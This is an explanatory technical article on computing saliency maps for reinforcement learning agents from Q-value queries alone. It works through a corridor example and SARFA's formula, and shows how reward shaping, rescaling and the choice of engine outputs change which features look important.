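# Explaining reinforcement learning agents when only their Q-function can be queried

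## What can an explainer see when only the Q-function can be queried?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Agents trained this way play chess, Go and Atari video games well, but most use neural networks too large for anyone to read. Explainable reinforcement learning is research that tries to work out why these agents act as they do. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts them by whether they try to explain an agent's overall behaviour, a stretch of play, or one action in one situation.

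Saliency maps mostly serve the last purpose. A saliency map scores each feature of the agent's input (a pixel, a chess piece, a sensor reading) by how much it mattered for an output, usually the agent's action. Some methods for computing one only require querying the Q-function, which estimates how much reward each available action will bring. The explainer, whether a person or a program, submits a situation and sees only these estimates.

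### A small agent, worked out by hand

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), an overview of the field, uses a small example in which an agent moves through a vertical corridor of five cells. The agent starts in one of the three middle cells, labelled s1, s2 and s3 from top to bottom, and moves up or down at each step. The episode ends when it enters the top or bottom cell. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move.

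The *state* is the agent's situation, here the cell it stands in. The agent's *actions* are up and down, and the *reward* is the number that the environment returns after each action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for every action, to each state. The best policy in the corridor is to go down everywhere. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the reward at the bottom is worth 1 if the agent earns it on the next step, 0.9 one step later, and 0.81 two steps later.

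Q(s,a) is the agent's estimate of the total future reward, discounted in this way, from taking action a in state s and following its policy afterwards. The *state value*, V(s), is the estimated future reward from state s under the agent's policy. A *greedy* agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so its V(s) is the largest Q-value in s. The *advantage* of an action, Q(s,a) minus V(s), is how much better or worse the action is than the agent's usual choice in that state.

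For an agent that has learned the corridor perfectly, each Q-value equals the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the next state. Going up from s2, for example, pays nothing and leads to s1, which is worth 0.81, so Q(s2, up) is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The other entries follow in the same way:

| State | Q(s, up) | Q(s, down) | V(s) | Advantage of up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1, beside the unrewarded end | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
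| s2 | 0.729 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.171 |
| s3, beside the reward | 0.81 | 1 | 1 | −0.19 |

The discount factor matters a good deal. Murphy works the same corridor with γ = 0, where only the last step before the reward has any value, and with γ = 1, where delay costs nothing and both actions in s2 come out equal to 1. (Murphy gives 1 for every state and action in that case, which overlooks the step up from s1. That step ends the episode with nothing.)

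Chess and Atari games have too many states for a table, so a neural network has to approximate the Q-function from experience. Some of its values will be wrong, so an explanation based on them shows the agent's estimates, not necessarily the true values.

A saliency map also needs a state that can be divided into features. Suppose the corridor agent is a small network that reads six pixels. Five represent the cells, with the agent's current cell lit, and the sixth represents a wall lamp that flickers at random and affects nothing. The explainer submits s2 with the lamp on and gets Q-values of 0.729 for up and 0.9 for down. It then darkens the lamp pixel and submits the altered state. This is a *perturbation*, a change to the input that removes or alters a feature. If both Q-values stay the same, the lamp scores zero. If either changes, the network depends on the lamp without good reason,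 and the map will show this.

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) did this on a larger scale in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. They blurred one small patch of an Atari frame at a time and measured how much the agent's output changed.

Suppose the explainer darkens the pixel that marks the agent's position. The image now shows an empty corridor, which is an *off-distribution state*, meaning one that the agent does not meet in training or play. The network still returns two Q-values, but what they mean is unclear.

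### The assumption and its origin

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019), presented at ICLR in 2020, makes this set-up explicit: "We only assume access to the agent's Q(s,a) function". It also assumes that the agent is greedy, so the action to explain is always the one with the highest Q-value. The paper's saliency method, SARFA, follows the same procedure as the corridor example. It removes a piece from the chessboard, queries the Q-values again, compares them with the old ones, and repeats this for the next piece. SARFA adds its own formula for the comparison.

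Puri and colleagues rely only on queries because they wanted a method that would work for any agent, however it came to play well. According to their plain-language account, *Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution (SARFA)* (2020), they first wanted to understand the chess moves of AlphaZero, an agent that learned by reinforcement, and in particular which pieces lay behind a move. Most of their chess experiments, however, use Stockfish, an engine that scores positions with a heuristic and searches ahead through possible continuations. The main alternative to perturbation is the gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. A gradient exists only where the program is differentiable. Stockfish isn't differentiable, so, as Puri and colleagues point out, gradient methods fail on it even for someone who has all of its code. They also object that the tiny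 changes behind a gradient lack physical meaning. For example, a chess player can picture the board without a knight, but not with 0.01 of a knight removed.

"Explain Your Move" also applies SARFA to a Go program, a second chess program and the Atari agents of Greydanus and colleagues. SARFA assumes access to an agent's Q-values, but the Atari agents produce action probabilities and a state value instead.

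*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that querying is useful for auditing AI systems in general because it works whatever the system's inner workings, and because the answers are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. The first advantage also applies to saliency maps, but the second applies only in part. The Q-values for an empty corridor are faithful to the network, but the agent never encounters an empty corridor in practice, so there is no actual behaviour for them to reflect.

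The explainer can choose any state, including one that never occurs in play, and read a number for every action. One submitted state with its answer is a *query*. In chess, the actions are the legal moves, and removing a piece can change which moves are legal, so SARFA compares only the moves that are legal both before and after the removal. Removing pieces one at a time from a position with all 32 on the board takes at most 31 queries: one for the original position and one for each piece except the two kings, which the rules require to stay on the board.

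The explainer can see nothing else. It has no access to gradients or to the weights, which are the numbers the network has learned. It also cannot see the memory that some agents carry from one moment to the next. For example, the Atari agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied have a recurrent layer, so their output depends on earlier frames as well as the current one. The training data, the reward function and the dynamics of the environment (the rule for which state follows which action) are also hidden. In the corridor, the explainer can learn that going down from s2 is worth 0.9, but not that this step leads to s3 or that the reward is at the bottom. Someone who studies a chess engine knows the rules of chess, but that knowledge did not come from the queries.

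### What Q-values add to the bare choice

In a stricter setting, an explainer would see only the agent's action, which for the corridor agent is down in s1, s2 and s3. The Q-values show that the choice matters much more in s1. A wrong step there loses all the reward, and the margin between the actions is 0.81. In s2 and s3, a wrong step leads to a detour of two moves, and the margin is under 0.2.

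Margins also make perturbations much more informative. Suppose switching off the lamp in s2 raises the value of going up from 0.729 to 0.88. Going down is still worth 0.9, so the agent still goes down, and an explainer who sees only actions would conclude that the lamp is irrelevant. The Q-values show both the increase and how close it came to reversing the decision.

The values of rejected actions are also useful to an explainer. Puri and colleagues discuss a chess position in which Stockfish plays a bishop to b6. Removing a certain black pawn leaves the value of that move unchanged but raises the value of a different bishop move. Only someone who can read both values can tell that the pawn affects the comparison between the moves but has little to do with the move Stockfish played.

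Other researchers use the margins to find the most important moments. *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) discusses measuring a state's importance as the largest Q-value minus the smallest. A version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) adopts as its baseline, uses the largest minus the second largest to pick clips of recorded play to show to people. The two measures agree in the corridor because it has only two actions. With more actions they can differ sharply. For example, a state with one disastrous action and several equally good ones scores high on the first measure and zero on the second. Neither measure reliably identifies what a person would find instructive. In a small version of Pac-Man, the largest-minus-smallest measure picked out states right beside the food, where a player needs little advice.

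Q-values have no fixed scale, either. If the reward in the bottom cell were 100 instead of 1, every Q-value and every margin would be a hundred times larger, but the agent would act the same way. Without the reward function, an explainer can compare margins within one agent but cannot tell whether a margin of 0.19 is large.

### Levels of access

Discussions of AI auditing usually classify access as black-box, grey-box or white-box. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and analysing outputs, grey-box access as a limited view of the inner workings, and white-box access as the full system, including its weights and gradients. It treats access to training data, code and documentation separately, as "outside-the-box" access. Puri and colleagues describe their agents as black boxes. That label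 fits a chess engine that reports an evaluation of each move, but it fits less well if the finished product only makes moves and seeing its Q-values requires special access. Casper and colleagues class comparable numbers, the sampling probabilities of a language model, as grey-box access, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) does the same with log-probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead uses "grey-box" for access to the logs and action traces of a deployed system. Because usage varies, it is safer to list exactly what the explainer has access to.

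| What the explainer holds | What it adds |
|---|---|
| The chosen action only | Which changes to the input flip the choice |
| Q-values of all actions | Margins between actions, and the value of the rejected ones |
| Q-values plus recorded play | Which states the agent really meets, and what followed |
| The above plus a simulator | Altered states that obey the rules, and a way to play them out |
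| The above plus gradients | Sensitivity to every input at once, without a query for each |
| All weights | The steps of the computation, and the means to alter them |
| The training run | The rewards and experience that shaped the Q-values |

The order is rough. Anyone who studies chess has a simulator from the start, and the gradient row stays empty for Stockfish at every level of access.

Having a simulator is different from being free to submit any state to the Q-function. With a simulator, an explainer can change the game and let it draw the new frame, as *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) did by moving the bricks in the Atari game Breakout. An explainer who can submit any state can also use frames the game would never draw, such as one with a blurred patch. With gradients, an explainer can approximate Q(s,a) around a given frame by a linear function of the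 pixels and use its coefficients as a saliency map, as *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes. Access to the training run provides information that later inspection of the Q-function cannot replace. For example, *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) keeps a running tally, while the agent learns, of the future states that contribute to each Q-value.

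### Explaining an output is a narrower task than explaining an agent

Yau and colleagues needed that tally because they wanted to explain what the agent expects an action to achieve. They observe that saliency methods highlight what in the present situation drives an action, but don't show this expected outcome. They distinguish both kinds of explanation from the internal computation that turns a state into a Q-value. They describe the Q-value as a "bottleneck on the information exposed" because it gives an action a score without showing how that score came about.

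The corridor shows that agents can have the same Q-values for different reasons. Suppose a second agent has γ = 0, so that only the next reward counts, and receives rewards of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for going down from s1, s2 and s3, and 0, 0.729 and 0.81 for going up. Its six Q-values match the first agent's, but they measure only immediate rewards, whereas the first agent's reflect a single reward up to four steps away. A third program might store the six values in a table, and a fourth might recompute them each time by searching ahead. As long as all four return the same values for every input, including unusual ones, any saliency map made from queries will be identical for all of them.

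## How is a saliency map computed from Q-values?

All perturbation methods for Q-values repeat the steps from the corridor example. They alter one feature of the original state s, query the Q-function at the perturbed state s′, and compare the Q-values for the two states. Each comparison yields one number, the feature's score. In the formulas below, â is the action that the greedy agent takes in s.

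Computing a saliency map for a state with k features takes k + 1 queries. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, give the number as 2k passes through the network, but the original state needs only one pass if the explainer saves the result. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction and interpolated the rest of the map. For their frames of 80 by 80 pixels, this reduced the number of perturbed frames from 6,400 to 256.

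The methods differ in how they alter a feature and in the formula they use to score its importance. Changing only the formula can make the same feature look like the most important one in the state or like an irrelevant one.

### Scores that subtract one answer from the other

The simplest formula comes from Iyer and colleagues:

S = Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â)

One program computes saliency for whole objects in the game Ms. Pac-Man. It finds each object by sliding a small picture of it across the frame, paints over the object with the background colour, and records how far the Q-value of the chosen action falls. The score is positive for a "good" object, whose presence raises the Q-value, and negative for a "bad" one. Whoever builds the explanation has to supply the object finder, since querying the Q-function doesn't reveal the boundaries between objects.

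This is close to Occlusion Sensitivity, an older image-classification method that slides a single-colour square across the picture. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) gives that method's score for Q-values as 1 − Q(s′, â). Once the explainer rescales the map to a fixed range, this score produces the same picture as the formula above, because the two scores differ by the same amount at every pixel.

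Two other methods from image classification alter many features at once. RISE covers the image with random masks. A pixel's score is roughly the average Q-value of â over the masked images in which that pixel stayed visible. LIME divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and blacks out different combinations of them. It then fits a simple weighted model that predicts the Q-value of â from the remaining patches, and uses the model's coefficients as the patches' scores. Like Occlusion Sensitivity, both methods use only the Q-value of the chosen action.

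Greydanus and colleagues use two formulas, one for the state value and one for the policy:

S = ½ (V(s) − V(s′))²

S = ½ ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖²

The second adds up the squared changes over all actions. Here π stands for the logits, the raw scores that a policy network turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues chose logits over probabilities because they gave sharper maps. An explainer that can only query the Q-function has no logits, but it can use the Q-values instead, as Huber and colleagues did. For a greedy agent, the largest Q-value can serve as V. Squaring removes the sign, so these maps don't distinguish a feature that helps from one that hurts. It also makes a change twice as large count four times as much.

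A saliency map can also measure the change in the advantage. Saulières lists one such method, by Yan (2023), which blurs the image around a pixel and uses the advantage function to score the effect. The most direct such score is the drop in the chosen action's advantage, A(s, â) − A(s′, â). For a greedy agent, the first term is always zero because â is the best action in s, so the score is how much lower the Q-value of â is than that of the best action in s′.

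### SARFA

Puri and colleagues developed SARFA because the earlier formulas highlighted the wrong chess pieces. In the position where Stockfish plays its bishop to b6, the move traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in the trap, but the formulas of Iyer and colleagues and of Greydanus and colleagues both mark it as important because removing it makes all of White's moves worse by about the same amount. Removing the white knight that protects b6 weakens the bishop's move there in particular. Removing the black pawn on c6, described earlier, helps only a competing bishop move.

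Puri and colleagues wanted a high score for the knight and low scores for the queen and pawn. What they call *specificity* rules out the queen, since it requires the perturbation to affect the chosen action more than the others. *Relevance* rules out the pawn, since it requires that the perturbation not mainly affect the other actions.

SARFA starts with a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

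P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a), with the sum over all actions

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

These shares only measure how â compares with the alternatives, and the greedy agent doesn't use them to choose actions. Δp measures specificity and is high when removing the feature greatly reduces â's share.

For relevance, SARFA leaves â out and takes a softmax over the remaining actions, before and after the perturbation. Call these shares P_rest. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much they changed:

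D = Σ P_rest(s′, a) × ln [P_rest(s′, a) / P_rest(s, a)], with the sum over all actions except â

D is 0 if the other actions keep their shares among themselves, and it has no upper limit. SARFA converts it into a similarity between 0 and 1, and combines this with Δp by a harmonic mean:

K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two inputs, so the score is low if either Δp or K is low. An ordinary average would wrongly give 0.5 to a feature whose removal changes nothing, since such a feature has Δp = 0 and K = 1. Puri and colleagues also tried the geometric mean and the minimum, but the harmonic mean best matched human experts' judgments of which chess pieces mattered.

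SARFA ignores moves that are legal in only one of the two positions, so the explainer has to recompute the original shares for each piece removed. If the removed piece is the one that makes the move â, the move is impossible and Q(s′, â) is undefined. Neither SARFA's formula nor the plain difference covers that case, so an implementation needs a separate rule for it.

### Three features, worked through

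Suppose the agent has three actions, A, B and C, with Q-values of 3, 2 and 1. It takes A. The state has three features:

- Removing feature 1 changes the Q-values to (1, 0, −1). Every action loses 2, as with White's queen.
- Removing feature 2 changes them to (1, 2, 1). Only A loses value, as with the knight.
- Removing feature 3 changes them to (3, 4, 1). A keeps its value and B gains 2, as with the pawn.

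The difference formula of Iyer and colleagues uses only the values of A. It gives 3 − 1 = 2 for each of features 1 and 2, and 3 − 3 = 0 for feature 3.

SARFA takes the exponentials of the Q-values 3, 2 and 1, which are about 20.09, 7.39 and 2.72 and add up to 30.19. A's share is 20.09 / 30.19 = 0.665. Between B and C alone, B's share is 0.731 and C's is 0.269.

Removing feature 1 shrinks every exponential by the same factor, so the shares don't change. Δp and the score are therefore both 0.

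Without feature 2, A's share falls to 2.72 / 12.83 = 0.212, so Δp = 0.453. The values of B and C don't change, which makes D = 0 and K = 1. The score is 2 × 0.453 / 1.453 = 0.62.

Without feature 3, the share of A falls to 20.09 / 77.40 = 0.259, so Δp = 0.406. The shares between B and C alone become 0.953 and 0.047. This gives D = 0.953 × ln(0.953 / 0.731) + 0.047 × ln(0.047 / 0.269) = 0.170 and K = 1 / (1 + 0.170) = 0.855. The score is 2 × 0.855 × 0.406 / (0.855 + 0.406) = 0.55.

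| Feature removed | New Q-values | Fall in Q(s, â) | ½ squared change in V | ½ squared change in all Q-values | Fall in advantage | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all actions lose 2) | (1, 0, −1) | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (A loses 2) | (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 3 (B gains 2) | (3, 4, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.55 |

Feature 1 ranks first in three columns, tied in one of them, and scores zero in the other two. Yet removing it doesn't change the agent's action, while removing either of the other features makes the agent switch to B.

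Anyone who implements SARFA from a second-hand description should check the definition of K. The appendix of Huber and colleagues defines K as the KL divergence itself instead of 1 / (1 + D). Taken literally, that reverses the relevance term. Feature 2 would score 0 because it doesn't affect the other actions, and feature 3 would score 0.24. The difference may just be loose notation.

### Why feature 3 still scores high

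The relevance term should discount features like feature 3, but feature 3 scores nearly as high as feature 2 because Δp doesn't fully measure what Puri and colleagues intended. The shares add up to 1, so A's share falls whenever B's value rises, even if A's own value stays the same. Only K can then discount the feature, and K hardly changes.

K barely changes because B already held 73% of the combined share of the two remaining actions, and D stays small when the leading action among the rest gains share. Even if the value of B rose without limit, D could not exceed ln(1 / 0.731) = 0.31, so K could not drop below 0.76. Δp, meanwhile, would keep growing, and the score would climb to 0.71. A feature that suppresses the runner-up more strongly therefore gets a higher score, which is the opposite of the intended effect.

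The discount is larger when the improvement goes to a weaker action. If removing a feature raised C from 1 to 4 and left A and B alone, D would be 0.83, K would be 0.55 and the score would be 0.48, still well above zero. For the score to fall to 0.1 with a Δp of 0.41, D would have to reach about 16.5. The improved action would then have to start at least 16.5 points below the best of the other alternatives, but the Q-values in this example span only 2 points.

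A more basic obstacle is that a formula that uses only the differences between actions can't distinguish a fall in A from a rise in B, except by comparing both with some other action. Subtracting 2 from every Q-value in (3, 4, 1) gives (1, 2, −1), which has the same softmax shares. Removing feature 2 gives (1, 2, 1), so for SARFA the two removals have the same effect on A and B and differ only in the position of C.

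It's debatable whether feature 3 should score low. Removing it switches the agent from A to B, so feature 3 lowering B's Q-value is a good answer to why the agent preferred A to B. Puri and colleagues instead ask what makes A a good move, and feature 3 plays no role in that. The plain difference in Q(s, â) gives feature 3 a score of zero, which answers their question better than SARFA's score does, but it gets feature 1 wrong.

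A similar effect may have appeared in practice. *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares SARFA with a plain occlusion score, computed after a softmax, on a simplified Pac-Man game. The two gave similar maps while there was plenty of food on the board, as the formula predicts when K is near 1, because SARFA then depends only on Δp. Near the end of the game, when little food was left, SARFA began to link nearby features to directions other than the one the agent took. The paper suggests that K becomes dominant, but doesn't explain why the amount of food should affect K. Another possible cause, based on the arithmetic above, is that Δp itself responds to changes in the other actions' Q-values. Nobody has tested which explanation is right.

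### State value and advantage in one number

Rearranging the definition of the advantage splits every Q-value into two parts:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a)

Only the advantage differs between actions, so only the advantage affects what a greedy agent does. The difference formula mixes them:

Q(s, â) − Q(s′, â) = [V(s) − V(s′)] + [A(s, â) − A(s′, â)]

In the example, the largest Q-value is 3 in the original state, and 1, 2 and 4 after removing features 1, 2 and 3 respectively. The score of 2 for feature 1 is 2 + 0, so it comes entirely from the drop in state value. The score of 2 for feature 2 is 1 + 1, so it comes equally from the drop in state value and from A falling behind the best action. The score of 0 for feature 3 is −1 + 1, because removing the feature raises the state value by 1 but puts A 1 behind the best action. A score of 0 can therefore mean that a feature has no effect or that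 it has two effects that cancel.

Huber and colleagues point out that explainers often ignore this ambiguity when they apply saliency maps to agents that output Q-values. For example, many Atari games print a running score on the screen, which indicates how well the game is going but gives no reason to move left or right. None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score, while maps from the other methods regularly did.

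The other maps still suit people who want to know what the agent's estimate of the situation depends on. *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP* (2025) distinguishes SARFA, which it describes as explaining the choice of a move, from its own method, which divides a position's evaluation among the pieces. A map of the evaluation should give White's queen a high score, but it is a mistake to read that map as an explanation of the choice.

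### Adding a number to every action

A greedy agent chooses the action with the highest Q-value in its current state, so adding 5 to every Q-value in that state does not change its choice. The amount added can differ from state to state, so Q(s, a) plus any function of s produces the same behaviour as Q(s, a).

Members of this family can arise in ordinary training. Programmers often add an extra reward to speed up learning, and Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which extra rewards leave the best policies unchanged. The programmer picks a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. Each step from s to the next state then earns an extra γΦ(next state) − Φ(s). This is called potential-based reward shaping. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) shows why it doesn't change the best policies. When the discounted extra rewards are added up over an episode, each step's +γΦ cancels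 the next step's −Φ, leaving the discounted Φ of the last state minus Φ of the first. If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the last state's term approaches 0 as the episode gets longer. In an episode that ends, it is enough to set Φ to 0 in the final states. Only −Φ of the starting state is left, and it is the same whatever the agent does.

The best achievable Q-values therefore shift by −Φ(s) for every action in s, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states in its account of the theorem. Conversely, if an extra reward depends only on the transition and preserves the best policies whatever the environment and its original rewards, it must have this form, apart from rescaling the reward or adding a constant. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that the same shift applies to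 the "soft" Q-function, a variant for agents that choose with some randomness.

For the corridor agent with γ = 0.9, using the state value as the potential gives 0.81 in s1, 0.9 in s2, 1 in s3, and 0 at both ends. A step down from s2 now earns 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0, and a step up earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171. An agent that learned perfectly from these rewards would have a Q-value of 0 for going down in every cell, and Q-values of −0.81, −0.171 and −0.19 for going up from s1, s2 and s3, which are the original agent's advantages. The two agents have quite different Q-functions even though they move the same way in every cell.

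Shaping changes the score of Iyer and colleagues by Φ(s′) − Φ(s). In the three-feature example, using the state value as the potential turns the Q-values for A, B and C into (0, −1, −2). Removing feature 1, 2 or 3 then gives (0, −1, −2), (−1, 0, −1) or (−1, 0, −3), respectively. The scores for the three features change from 2, 2 and 0 to 0, 1 and 1. Features 1 and 2 were joint first, and now features 2 and 3 are, although shaping leaves the agent's choice unchanged in all four states. With another potential, the scores could be any three numbers. The new scores match the advantage column of the table, so the advantage-based score is the difference formula applied to one particular Q-function in the family.

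Adding a constant c to every Q-value in a state doesn't change SARFA's scores, because it multiplies every exponential by exp(c), and that factor cancels in each share. The factor cancels separately in s and s′, so the constant can differ between the two states.

Adding a constant to all of a state's Q-values changes the state-value score of Greydanus and colleagues. Their policy score also changes under such a shift, whether it is computed from Q-values or logits, even though adding a constant to all the logits leaves every action probability the same. The policy score would not change if it were computed from softmax probabilities. On the three-feature example, it would then be 0, 0.17 and 0.19.

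If a perturbed frame or board never occurs in training, shaping theory doesn't determine what the network returns for it. But the argument doesn't depend on training. A few lines of code wrapped around a finished Q-function could add the same constant to every action's Q-value, with a different constant for each input. The agent would still choose the same action on every input, real or perturbed, but the saliency map of Iyer and colleagues would change.

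### Multiplying every Q-value

The corridor with a reward of 100 illustrates a general result in *Calculus on MDPs*, that multiplying all rewards by a positive number doesn't change which policies are best. Experimenters routinely rescale rewards this way. For instance, Huber and colleagues rescaled their game rewards so that the smallest possible reward was 1.

The formula of Iyer and colleagues handles this well. All its scores grow or shrink together, and a map that the explainer rescales to a fixed range looks the same as before. SARFA's do not, because exponentials respond to the size of the differences between Q-values:

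| Change to the Q-function | Fall in Q(s, â) for features 1, 2, 3 | SARFA for features 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Subtract the state value | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0.62, 0.55 |
| Multiply by 10 | 20, 20, 0 | 0, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 0.2, 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.09, 0.05 |

When the Q-values are large, the best action has a share close to 1. Δp is then close to 1 if removing the feature puts another action clearly ahead of A, and close to 0 if A stays clearly ahead. When the Q-values are small, all the shares are nearly equal, and Δp is roughly proportional to the drop in A's lead over the average action. So SARFA measures quite different quantities depending on the scale of the rewards.

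Rescaling the Q-values can even reverse the order of features. Suppose removing a fourth feature gives Q-values of (2, 1.9, 1.9), which leaves A barely ahead. On the original scale, feature 4 scores 0.46, below feature 3 at 0.55. With all Q-values multiplied by 0.1, feature 4 scores 0.06, above feature 3 at 0.05. With all of them multiplied by 10, feature 4 scores 0.26 and feature 3 scores 1.00.

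The relevance term K also depends on the scale of the Q-values. For feature 3, K is 0.855 on the original scale, above 0.99 when the Q-values are ten times smaller, and above 0.9999 when they are ten times larger. Rescaling in either direction almost eliminates the modest discount that K applied to feature 3.

The scale of the Q-values also puts a ceiling on the scores. Δp can't be larger than P, the share that A started with, so no feature can score above 2P / (1 + P). In the example the ceiling is 0.80. In a chess position with 30 legal moves, where the best move is half a point better than all the others, that move's share is only 0.054, and no piece can score above about 0.10. If the engine gave its evaluations in hundredths of a point, the share and the ceiling would both be almost 1. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, as Puri and colleagues do before comparing methods, removes the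 ceiling but doesn't restore the order of the features.

A softmax usually has a temperature, a number that divides all the values before the exponentials are taken. SARFA's formula has none, which is equivalent to a temperature of 1 whatever the units of reward. An explainer could instead use the gap between the highest and lowest Q-value in the original state as the temperature, so that the scores don't depend on the units. However, a state where all the actions are almost equally good would then produce a map as vivid as one where the choice is critical.

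### Two actions, and features that count against the choice

With only two actions, SARFA's relevance term has no effect. Excluding â leaves one action, which holds all the remaining probability before and after any perturbation, so D is always 0 and K is always 1. The score reduces to 2Δp / (1 + Δp), which depends only on the margin between the two actions.

The corridor agent is such a case. Switching off the lamp in s2 changed only the value of going up, the action the agent rejects, raising it to 0.88. By the relevance criterion, the lamp should therefore score near zero, but SARFA gives it 0.07, with no discount. If the reward at the bottom were 100 instead of 1, the same lamp would score 0.21.

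Δp is negative when removing a feature increases the share of â, which means the feature counted against the action the agent took. If Δp is between −K and 0, the score is negative. As Δp falls towards −K, the denominator approaches zero and the score heads towards minus infinity. If Δp is below −K, the numerator and denominator are both negative, so the score is positive.

Ordinary Q-values can produce this. Suppose an agent's Q-values for actions A, B and C are (3, 2, −2), and removing a feature changes them to (10, 2, 3). Then Δp = −0.271 and K = 0.298, and the score is −6.1. If removing the feature gave (10, 2, 4) instead, K would fall to 0.239, Δp would hardly change, and the score would be +4.3. The feature clearly works against A in both cases, but a one-point difference in the value of C, an action the agent would not choose, moves the feature from the bottom of the saliency ranking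 to the top.

Puri and colleagues define saliency as a number between 0 and 1, so they evidently don't intend scores like these, but their paper gives no rule for negative Δp. The simplest fix is to set the score to zero when Δp is negative. The map would then show only the features that favour the chosen action, so a ghost that makes the agent's move riskier without changing which move it chooses would look the same as an empty stretch of wall. The signed difference of Iyer and colleagues would instead mark the ghost as a "bad" object.

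## Which agents really offer a Q-function to query?

The appendix to "Explain Your Move" lists the agents on which Puri and colleagues ran SARFA. Unlike the corridor agent, none of them learned a table or network of Q-values and acted greedily on it.

| Agent | Game | How it chooses | Numbers available for each action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10 | Chess | Searches ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a hand-built formula | A search score |
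| MiniGo | Go | A network with a policy and a value output guides a search | A probability from the network, an average value from the search |
| LeelaZero | Chess | The same | The same |
| A3C agents | Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders | A policy network gives a probability to each action | A logit |

Puri and colleagues don't specify which of these numbers they used as Q, or in what units. The units matter because SARFA's scores change with the scale of the Q-values. For LeelaZero, the paper links to Leela Zero, which plays Go, but the maps show chess positions. Puri and colleagues presumably used the chess counterpart, Leela Chess Zero.

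### Search scores

In chess, the natural reward is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, so a true Q-value would be the expected result after a given move. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Evaluation* page, an engine that could search every line to the end would return only these three values. Real engines stop searching before the end of the game, so they return an estimate of the position's value.

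Stockfish gives its estimate on a scale based on pawns, which doesn't convert neatly into expected results. Its documentation includes curves that convert scores into chances of winning, but they are for version 15.1, from 2022, and come from games between equally strong copies at one time limit. Against a weak opponent, Stockfish can win even from a position it scores as negative.

The conversion matters most in lopsided positions. Suppose removing one piece lowers the chosen move's score from 12 pawns to 7, and removing another lowers it from 0.5 to −1. The difference formula of Iyer and colleagues gives the first piece 5 and the second 1.5. But White is winning easily at both 12 and 7, so the first removal barely changes the expected result, while the second turns a slight advantage into a disadvantage. The second piece would rank higher if the difference were measured in expected reward.

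Stockfish also doesn't normally compute an accurate score for every move. It uses alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than the best move found so far. This gives only an upper bound on the rejected move's score. SARFA needs a value for each alternative, so the explainer has to make the engine search each move separately. In a position with 30 legal moves, one query takes 30 searches.

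These scores also change with thinking time. If the engine has a fixed number of seconds, it may search deeper after a piece is removed, because there are fewer moves to consider. The change in score would then reflect both the missing piece and the deeper search. Fixing the depth avoids this, at least roughly. Engines also reuse stored results from earlier searches, so an explainer should clear them between queries, or the query order could affect the map.

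MiniGo and LeelaZero follow the design of AlphaZero. *A neural network-based chess engine capable of natural language commentary* (Butner) describes the two outputs of such a network. One is an estimate of the probability that the side to move is winning, and the other is the probability, for each legal move, that it is the best. Neither is a Q-value. The closest equivalent is the average value that the search records for each move as it explores the positions that follow. However, AlphaZero-style programs usually play the move the search visited most often, which isn't always the one with the highest average, and the averages for rarely visited moves are very unreliable.

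An explainer who knows the rules can also play each move on the board and read the network's value for the resulting position. This gives a proper estimate for every move, but SARFA's softmax handles the narrow range of these values badly. In a Go position with 250 legal moves, where one certainly wins (value 1) and the rest certainly lose (value −1), the winning move's softmax share is only 2.72 / (2.72 + 249 × 0.37), or about 0.03, and no stone on the board can score above 0.06.

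This makes the published Go comparison hard to interpret. In the position Puri and colleagues show, the formula of Greydanus and colleagues highlights nearly every stone, the formula of Iyer and colleagues highlights only a few, and SARFA highlights the group of stones under attack. Either the formulas or the choice of input numbers may explain the difference.

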